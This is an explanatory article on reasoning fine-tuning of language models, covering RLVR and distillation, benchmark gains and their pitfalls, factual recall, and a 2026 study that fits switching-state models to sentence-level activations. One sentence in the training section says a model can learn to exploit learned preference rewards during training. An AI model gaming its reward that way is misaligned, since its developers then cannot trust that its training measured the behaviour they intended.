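# Reasoning fine-tuning and the claim that it gives language models a richer latent policy structure

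## Base models, reasoning models and the claim about hidden states

Reasoning fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model write out a long worked solution before answering. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made the practice well known, and models trained this way do much better on hard mathematics problems than the models they start from. Researchers disagree about what the training changes inside the model. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) that it reorganises the model's internal activity into a richer pattern of recurring modes. Others see a smaller change, in which the model more reliably uses abilities it already had.

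### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal parameters (its weights) to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model with this training and no fine-tuning for reasoning is a base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues documents. It will often answer a question if the text so far looks like an exam paper, but it hasn't been trained to be an assistant.

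To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is, by replacing each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at $T = 1$, lowering $T$ to 0.6 changes them to roughly 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. The text then varies less from one run to the next, even though the weights have not changed. DeepSeek-AI used a temperature of 1 to generate answers for R1's first round of reinforcement learning and 0.6 to test the finished model. It avoided always taking the most probable token because that made long outputs repeat themselves more often.

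Because sampling is random, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k = 1, this is the model's average accuracy.

A model's trace is the chain of reasoning steps it writes before its answer. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-AI found that R1's traces averaged 8,793 tokens per problem. The entire output of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long traces of this kind, averaged 711 tokens per problem.

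A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, and the top layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a trace of 5,000 tokens produces 160,000 vectors. Researchers can record these activations or alter them while the model writes, for instance by adding a fixed vector, known as a steering vector, that shifts the model's behaviour in some direction.

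### Two routes to a reasoning model

One way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it under that name as a final stage of fine-tuning. The cleanest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek-AI trained directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base without showing it any worked solutions.

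1. For each question the model samples 16 answers, each with its own trace. The limit was 32,768 tokens per answer at first and twice that later.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with a further reward for putting the trace and the answer in the required format. The program does not judge the reasoning in the trace.
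3. The procedure compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question, which gives its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. The update has a cap on its size and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

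If we ignore the format reward and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a mistake in the middle of a trace that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it.

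DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such updates, with 32 questions in each. The traces grew longer during training, although the reward did not directly favor length. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. These habits may not have originated in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI notes that the base model's training text included a good deal of mathematics and code, with reasoning traces among it, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. By its account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

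The other route is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The training objective is still next-token prediction, as it was for the base model, but on different text. DeepSeek-AI sampled several answers to each question from a partly trained version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples, of which the mathematical ones average about 6,100 tokens. Another 200,000 or so examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks brought the total to roughly 800,000. DeepSeek-AI then trained several smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on this collection, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Because the distilled models were also trained on general assistant tasks, differences between them and their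 base models may not come from the reasoning examples alone.

RLVR and distillation both raise the probability of successful traces. RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model itself has just sampled, whereas distillation can train a small model on solutions it would almost never have written.

R1's training combined supervised learning and reinforcement learning. It began with supervised training on a few thousand readable example traces, followed by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, supervised training on the collection of 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. To judge helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-AI used learned models of human preference, which a model can learn to exploit during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says this risk explains the order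 of the stages, because such rewards become feasible only once the earlier stages have made the reasoning skills solid.

Harrasse and colleagues compare three base models with the versions that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1. Their fourth pair is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed QwQ-32B, put "the Power of Reinforcement Learning" in the title of its announcement. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cites that announcement.

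| Starting model | Reasoning model | Route | Among the four pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR alone | No |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised training and reinforcement learning in turn | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation alone | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation alone | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation alone | Yes |
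| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Includes reinforcement learning | Yes |

### Policies and latent policy states

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model's next-token probabilities for every possible text. The policy isn't hidden, because anyone who can run the model can give it a text and read the probabilities.

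A latent policy state is a different sort of thing. Harrasse and colleagues cut each trace into sentences and record one activation per sentence, at its last token and at a single layer. They then suppose that at every sentence the model is in one of a small number of modes, and that the mode governs how the activation will move between this sentence and the next. One mode might cover stretches of calculation, and another might cover stretches where the model doubts and rechecks its work. The mode is the latent policy state, or state for short. Papers also call it a regime. No instrument reads it directly: an analyst infers it from the activations, with a statistical model that assumes from the start that such modes exist. It also describes movement among activations, not the choice of words, so the link from a state to a policy in the strict sense is itself something to establish. (Many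 papers use "hidden state" for the activation. That is a vector of thousands of numbers, while a latent policy state is a single label.)

The statistical model is a switching dynamical system. At each step, a hidden state selects one of several linear rules for moving a vector to the next step, and the state itself may switch between steps with certain probabilities. Harrasse and colleagues choose the number of states using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a closer fit and penalizes every extra parameter. They also measure persistence, the share of transitions between steps in which the inferred state stays the same. If a trace of six sentences has states 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the state stays the same in three of the five transitions, so persistence is 0.6.

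### The claim and its rivals

Harrasse and colleagues claim that reasoning fine-tuning changes how a model's internal activity is organised over a whole trace, beyond any improvement in its skill at single tokens. They fit switching dynamical systems to the traces of base and reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH-500) and one of broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). They report that the reasoning models have a "richer latent-policy organization". The most consistent difference they find is that switches between states follow a more definite pattern, further from uniform random switching. The number of states in regular use and their persistence also change, but differently across models, so the word "persistent" in the title is stronger than the claim in the text. They also claim that the states matter for behaviour, since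 interventions based on them improve answers. They limit these claims to tasks with a written trace and make none about tool use or long-horizon planning.

Harrasse and colleagues also suggest a cause. RLVR rewards a whole trace at once, which may favour a model that settles on a strategy and stays with it, while next-token prediction does not favour this. However, three of their four reasoning models were distilled from R1 by next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. Any persistence in those three must have come from the text of R1's traces. That is possible, since R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning, but the argument as stated applies directly only to QwQ-32B.

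Other accounts could explain all or part of the same measurements:

- The base model may already have the relevant abilities, such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end, and fine-tuning may mainly teach it when to use them.
- Reasoning models write much longer traces, and length alone could raise accuracy and also give the fitting procedure more steps in which to find states.
- Fine-tuning may concentrate the model's sampling on solutions that the base model also produces, only less often, so that traces become more alike and more regular without any new way of reasoning.
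- The discrete states may be an artefact of the statistical fit, which divides activity into separate modes whether or not the activity has them; Gupta and Kumar argue in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* that boundaries between phases are only weakly marked in the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Several of these accounts may be true together. A model that has learned when to check its work will write longer traces, and if it checks at similar points every time, its traces will also be more alike. The first account is compatible with the claim of Harrasse and colleagues, because using old abilities at better moments could well produce a more definite pattern of switching in the activations. The artefact account conflicts with that claim more directly, but even if it is right, base and reasoning models could still differ in how their activations move continuously, without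 having separate states.

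## What changes on mathematics and knowledge tests

Harrasse and colleagues set out to explain why reasoning models do so much better than base models, but their evidence is mostly about activations, so the test scores have to come from other studies. Those studies show very large gains on hard mathematics, less consistent gains on science questions, and often a loss on plain factual recall. Base models are hard to test fairly, which inflates some of the gains.

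### The tests

| Test | What it asks | Used by Harrasse and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, SVAMP | Word problems in school arithmetic | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and similar topics | Yes |
| AIME | 30 harder competition problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer | No |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects | Yes |
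| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | No |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions, chosen to be hard for GPT-4 | No |

The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly every problem on the mathematics tests, which are now useful mainly for studying smaller models.

### Gains in mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and the models they were trained from. In each pair below, taken from their results, the starting model is a base model. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten attempts per problem on AIME and three on the other two tests.

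| Base model | Reasoning model | Route | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 8.9 → 57.3 | 6.8 → 40.0 | 62.1 → 87.0 | 29.8 → 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | RLVR | 10.7 → 57.0 | 3.7 → 34.7 | 42.8 → 88.4 | 33.8 → 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-14B | RLVR | 8.0 → 11.3 | 2.7 → 10.7 | 64.2 → 75.0 | 49.2 → 39.1 |
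| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL | RLVR | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 27.4 → 60.1 | 2.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL | RLVR | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 13.1 → 24.3 | 2.4 → 5.6 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has the same teacher and training collection as the three distilled models that Harrasse and colleagues study. DAPO-Qwen-32B starts from the same base model as QwQ-32B. Both go from solving about one in ten AIME 2024 problems to solving more than half. R1-Zero improved even more. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its accuracy on the test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, and reached 86.7% when only the most common of several sampled answers counted.

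Not every recipe does this. The SimpleRL models gained much less on AIME than on MATH-500, and two of them started from base models that solved no AIME problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B more than doubled its MATH-500 score but still solved almost no AIME problems, so a big gain on MATH-500 doesn't by itself show that a model can handle harder problems.

This comparison leaves out GSM8K because neither Huan and colleagues nor DeepSeek-AI included it in their main tests. It is presumably too easy for their models, which makes it a convenient source of traces for studying activations but a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects ability.

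### How far to trust the size of the gains

AIME has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error that comes from the choice of problems is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error is about 9 points on one year's AIME, 3.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.2 on MATH-500. Averaging over ten attempts doesn't remove this error, because the problems stay the same. A 48-point gain on AIME is too large for this error to explain, but a difference of three or four points between two reasoning models is not, and a second training run with another random seed could reverse it.

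Answer format is a bigger worry. A marking program that looks for the answer in a particular place will mark a correct solution wrong if a base model puts the answer elsewhere. Guessing on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions would score about 25%, yet Llama-3.1-8B scores 2.4%. Qwen2.5-32B scores 42.8% on MATH-500, 21 points below the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. These scores probably reflect answer format more than ability, and any gain measured from them is too large.

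Using a chat model as the baseline roughly corrects for this. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has ordinary assistant training but does not write long traces, and Huan and colleagues measured it at 80.0% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on AIME 2024. Compared with this model, DAPO-Qwen-32B's gain shrinks from 45.6 points to 8.4 on MATH-500, but only from 46.3 to 40.3 on AIME 2024. The comparison may overcorrect, because assistant training usually includes some mathematics.

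Test settings can also lower scores. In one experiment by Harrasse and colleagues, Qwen-14B scored only 5.5% on MATH-500 with a majority vote among sampled answers, while Huan and colleagues measured 64.2% for the untuned Qwen2.5-14B. The 5.5% is far too low to reflect the model's ability, whichever version was tested. A tight limit on answer length could explain it.

Contamination is the possibility that test problems were in the training text. The MATH-500 problems come from a collection published in 2021, years before Qwen2.5. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in more than half of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did so in under 4%. Contamination may also affect the GSM8K results, because Harrasse and colleagues use 7,473 problems, the same number as in its official training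 set, which developers are free to train on.

The distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B cannot have gained on AIME 2025 by memorising the exam, because DeepSeek-AI released the model before the contest took place in February 2025. Its score rose from 6.8% to 40.0%, a gain of 33 points, compared with 48 points on AIME 2024. Some of the difference between the two gains may be due to contamination, and some to harder problems in 2025.

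Another objection is that scores can rise even when the reward is random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points under correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. This may be its habit of reasoning in code, which became more frequent. The effect often did not appear in Llama and OLMo models, which suggests that it is specific to Qwen rather than general to RLVR. Three of the four pairs of Harrasse and colleagues involve distillation, which uses no reward, so the finding does not apply directly to them. But it shows that a Qwen2.5-Math model, the base of their smallest pair, can easily improve on MATH-500 without learning new mathematics.

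### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

In their main experiment, Huan and colleagues tested whether mathematics training improves anything besides mathematics. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate long traces from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, using only traces with correct answers. Another was trained with RLVR on the same problems. A further copy imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode switched off, and it reached only 16.0% on AIME 2024.

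| Test | Base | Imitation of long traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
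| CoQA (dialogue about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies score about equally well on AIME and MATH-500 but differ on the other tests. Reinforcement learning raised every score, while imitation lowered seven of the twelve, including all four on tests that don't require long reasoning.

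The survey of released models points the same way. To compare them, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{Transferability Index} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

A negative value means the model improved in mathematics and got worse elsewhere. On the tests that need no long reasoning, all nine imitation-trained models in the main comparison had negative values, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had positive ones.

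This contrast should be read with caution because relative gains become very large when the base score is very low. ACPBench supplies almost nine-tenths of the reinforcement learning copy's relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests, and the base model's 10.7% on its multiple-choice questions again looks like a problem of format. The plain average of the other three tests rises from 36.6% to 37.5% under imitation and to 46.2% under reinforcement learning. Excluding ACPBench therefore increases the advantage of reinforcement learning, but imitation no longer seems to transfer.

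The models in the survey also had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitation models started from chat models, which already did well on instruction-following, so their scores could fall a long way. All the models trained with reinforcement learning started from base models. The controlled experiment removes that difference, but its learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was 50 times higher for imitation. The larger updates, rather than imitation itself, could have caused some of the damage.

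Huan and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their description of the losses as forgetting. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B can answer with its reasoning mode on or off, using the same weights. With reasoning on, it scores 5.5% on HaluEval and 42.9% on IFEval, but with reasoning off it scores 70.7% and 90.5%. The model can't have forgotten skills it still shows with reasoning off. The reasoning trace itself must be lowering the scores, perhaps by running past a length limit or putting the answer where the marking program can't detect it. OlympiadBench scores may also have suffered, because on that test and most of the others where imitation did badly, the team always took the most probable token, which encourages repetition.

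They also measured how far each copy had moved from the base model. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, was 0.084 on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation of solutions without long reasoning. The average position of the activations, reduced to two dimensions, moved by 8.5 units on mathematics problems under reinforcement learning and by 19.2 under imitation of long traces. Three of the four model pairs behind the claim about latent policy states come from distillation. Some of any large change in their hidden activity may therefore come from imitation, and would not appear if similar mathematics scores were reached another way.

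### Recall and reasoning

A question on MMLU-Pro may require recalling a formula and then calculating with it, so a model can improve by working more carefully with facts it already had or by following the answer format better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports MMLU-Pro scores of 68.9% for R1-Zero and 84.0% for R1, which share a base model. R1 is no better at recalling facts, scoring 30.1% to R1-Zero's 30.3% on SimpleQA, where there is almost nothing to work out.

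Base models provide a cleaner test of how fine-tuning affects recall. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models and their counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of factual questions, in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They showed base models three worked examples to deal with the format problem, and used another language model to judge whether the answers were correct.

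| Base model | Reasoning model | Route | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | RLVR | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised training, then RLVR | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |

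Harrasse and colleagues use the pairs in the first two rows. Both reasoning models recall fewer facts on TriviaQA, and the Llama model's score falls by a quarter, so any richer organisation in its activations does not come with better factual recall.

Yao and colleagues conclude that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning improves factual accuracy, while either one alone tends to reduce it. The reductions are well supported. The evidence for improvement comes from four models, three of which were compared with a chat model or with their own non-reasoning mode. On SimpleQA, R1 beat the chat model DeepSeek-V3 by 4.7 points, but the other gains are a point or less and close to noise. The TriviaQA gains of two to four points are more reliable because that test has 17,944 questions.

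Accuracy does not distinguish a false answer from a refusal. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead counts untruthful answers and wrong judgements, and finds many more of them on three hallucination tests after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long traces. It also examines 200 cases that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traces most of the errors to wrong steps in the reasoning. Cases selected this way can show how R1 fails, but not how often its reasoning leads to a correct answer where V3 gave a wrong one.

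Training can also reinforce a model's errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) follows six models through further training on factual questions. It finds that training recipes designed for reasoning sometimes reward a false statement the model has just made up, and the model then becomes substantially more likely to repeat it.

Writing a trace can still improve recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the trace from that of the training by asking the same models the same factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly answered 20.6% of a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with reasoning off and about 28% with it on. About 90% of the questions need only a single fact, and the more complex ones did not benefit more, so breaking problems into steps probably doesn't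 explain the gain.

Part of the gain appeared even when meaningless filler replaced the trace. The rest seems to come from related facts that the model writes in the trace. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. When Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning off again and supplied the list without the answer, the model was still right. An obvious weakness of this method is that the listed facts may be wrong. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared traces for the same question.

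In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall without it.

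The definitions skew the result somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as unknown if it fails any of four. Some "recall failures" may therefore just reflect badly phrased questions. The recovery under reasoning is still informative because the questions are the same with reasoning on and off.

The studies by Gekhman and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues measure the effect of writing a trace with fixed weights, while Yao and colleagues measure the combined effect of new weights and longer traces. A model can therefore lose facts, or access to them, during fine-tuning and still do better with a trace than without one. Training mostly on mathematics may also leave models poor at using their traces for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to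 the question raised the factual recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two tests. The same words did not help on mathematics problems, and the researchers suspect this is because RLVR had already taught the models to reason well about them. The gains in recall are small, but they are consistent with training having improved reasoning more for mathematics than for recall.

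### What changes in the written traces

Fine-tuning makes traces longer and fills them with checking, backtracking and restatement. The rise of words like "wait" in R1-Zero is one sign of this. Huan and colleagues instead counted shifted tokens, meaning tokens whose rank differs between the fine-tuned model and the base model. They took the text written by each of their trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base and checked how the base model would have ranked each token.

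In one example puzzle, 10 treeks balance 3 squigs plus a goolee, and a squig balances 2 treeks plus a goolee. The question is how many treeks balance a squig. The copy trained with reinforcement learning set up two equations, substituted one into the other and answered 3. Only 15 of its tokens had shifted. The copy trained to imitate long traces reached the same result just as directly, then wrote "Where did I go wrong?" and derived it three more times before answering. It had 390 shifted tokens, many of them words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "check".

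Longer texts can contain more shifted tokens, so the two counts exaggerate the difference in style. Even so, the two copies have nearly equal scores on AIME, which suggests that a model can improve greatly at mathematics without adopting R1's expressions of self-doubt on easy problems. Asked to write a resignation email, the imitating copy debated the instructions, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. Yao and colleagues saw similar loops on factual questions, where models trained by only one of the two routes kept rewording the same faulty reasoning. They also found traces that led to one answer but were followed by a different final answer.

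It is less clear whether the extra checking reflects a better ability to find mistakes. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the same kind of experiment on five skills: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, retrieving facts such as theorems, and finding an error planted in a solution. Reinforcement learning gave a fairly even profile across these skills. Imitation often produced a peak in error-finding or calculation, but scores below the base model's in simulation and listing cases. However, the error-finding score requires an explicit self-check as well as a correct answer, so it favours a model that habitually states its checks.

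These differences in style affect any analysis that treats each sentence of a trace as a step. A distilled model that solves, expresses doubt, restates and solves again produces sentences of more distinct kinds, in a more recognisable order, than a base model that writes a short solution and stops. Some of the extra structure that Harrasse and colleagues find in the activations could simply reflect the structure of the text.

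## Fitting a model of switching states to hidden activity

Harrasse and colleagues released their paper as a preprint on 20 July 2026, and its public listing names no journal or conference. They fit a kind of model that Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) had already used in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* to describe sentence-by-sentence activations with switching regimes. The new step is to run the same procedure on traces from a reasoning model and from its base model. The team treats the differences as the effect of fine-tuning.

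### From a trace to a series of short vectors

For each sentence, the team keeps the activation at the last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so that activation can draw on the whole sentence and everything before it. The team also tried averaging over all the tokens in a sentence, but the averages separated the states less clearly and made the next step harder to predict. Those are reasonable grounds for using the last token, although picking the representation with the clearest states also makes the procedure more likely to find clear states.

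Harrasse and colleagues recommend middle layers (layer 20 for the 1.5B Qwen model, 22 for Llama and 28 for the 14B Qwen model). They advise against the last layers, where activations mostly reflect the token the model is about to write. Yet their benchmark-by-benchmark results for these three pairs come from layers 27, 31 and 47, which they list as final layers. The averages over middle layers and those over final layers point in the same direction in nearly every case, so the discrepancy probably doesn't change the overall result.

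A full activation is too long to use directly. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers, so a linear rule for turning one such vector into the next would need a matrix of almost 17 million entries for every state. The team therefore compresses the activations with an encoder called CEBRA. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA for recordings of brain activity and behaviour. CEBRA is contrastive, which means that it learns to place the two members of a "positive" pair close together and other examples further apart. Here a positive pair is two neighbouring sentences from the same trace. Pulling neighbours together could by itself make activity look persistent, and one of the paper's checks retrains the encoder without neighbouring pairs.

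The usual alternative to CEBRA is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Harrasse and colleagues derive a condition under which CEBRA should predict better than PCA. Roughly, CEBRA must separate the states' predictions by enough to outweigh any increase in the error from confusing them. By their count, the condition holds in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and only 4 of 16 for base models, though in one place they write that it holds for every combination of model and benchmark. The condition also compares upper bounds on the prediction errors, not the errors themselves, so it can't settle which method predicts better. If the count is meaningful, CEBRA suits reasoning models better than base models, which complicates a comparison between the two.

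### The switching model

Write $z_t$ for the compressed vector of sentence $t$. If the next sentence is in state $k$, the model assumes that

$$z_{t+1} = A_k z_t + b_k + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_k).$$

Each state $k$ has its own matrix $A_k$, offset $b_k$ and amount of noise. The entry $T_{ij}$ of the transition matrix $T$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ at the next sentence.

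Suppose $z$ were a single number, and the rule were $0.9z + 0.1$ in state 2 and $0.5z - 1$ in state 3. Starting from $z = 0.8$, the rule predicts 0.82 in state 2 and −0.6 in state 3. If the next sentence's value is near −0.6, state 3 is the more plausible label for that sentence.

The following invented trace answers a question about a baker who makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 and eats 2.

| Sentence | State | Activity |
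|---|---|---|
| We need the number of rolls left at the end of the day. | 1 | Setting up |
| The baker made 4 trays with 12 rolls on each. | 1 | Setting up |
| 4 × 12 = 48, so there were 48 rolls. | 2 | Calculating |
| She sold 30, and 48 − 30 = 18. | 2 | Calculating |
| Wait, the question also mentions that she ate 2. | 3 | Checking |
| I left those out. | 3 | Checking |
| 18 − 2 = 16. | 2 | Calculating |
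| There are 16 rolls left. | 2 | Calculating |

The fitting procedure uses only the vectors and assigns the states arbitrary numbers. An analyst then labels each state with an activity by looking at which sentences fall into it.

Neither the states nor the rules are known at the start, so the team estimates them together by expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between the two:

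1. With the current rules and switching probabilities, compute the probability of each state at each sentence, given all the vectors in the trace.
2. Refit each state's $A_k$, $b_k$ and noise by least squares, giving each step a weight equal to the probability that it belongs to that state.
3. Update the transition matrix from the expected number of moves between each pair of states.
4. Repeat for 50 rounds, then give each sentence its most probable state.

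The first step assigns labels using later sentences in the trace as well as earlier ones, so a program labelling the trace as the model writes it could not always assign the same labels. In the third step, the formula adds the same small constant to the count for every possible move. Harrasse and colleagues describe this as encouraging persistence, but it nudges the switching probabilities towards uniform. If it has any effect, it should work against their finding.

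The number of states, $K$, has to come from outside this loop, because adding states almost always improves the fit. The team picks the $K$ with the lowest value of

$$\text{BIC}(K) = -2\ell_K + n_K \log N, \qquad n_K = K(K-1) + K\left(d^2 + d + \tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\right),$$

where $\ell_K$ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model, $N$ is the number of sentences and $d$ is the length of the compressed vectors. If $d$ were 3, going from three states to four would add 24 parameters. With 100 sentences, the fourth state would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 0.55 per sentence to pay for itself. With 1,000 sentences, 0.08 would be enough. A larger sample of exactly the same kind of activity can therefore justify more states, and reasoning models write longer traces than base models.

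The paper is inconsistent about whether this choice happens once per trace or once per run of the fit. The published averages look like whole numbers averaged over a few runs, which suggests one choice per run. Either way, longer traces mean a larger $N$ for the same number of problems.

### Four measures

From each fit the team computes four numbers.

- The effective number of states counts the states in regular use.
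- Persistence is the average of the diagonal entries of $T$, the probabilities of staying put. This differs slightly from the share of transitions in which the state stays the same, because it gives a rare state as much weight as a common one. In the baker's trace the share is 4 out of 7, or 0.57, and the average of the three diagonal entries is 0.56.
- The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far each row of $T$ is from uniform switching, in which every state is equally likely to come next. For row $i$ it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |T_{ij} - 1/K|$, and the team averages over rows.
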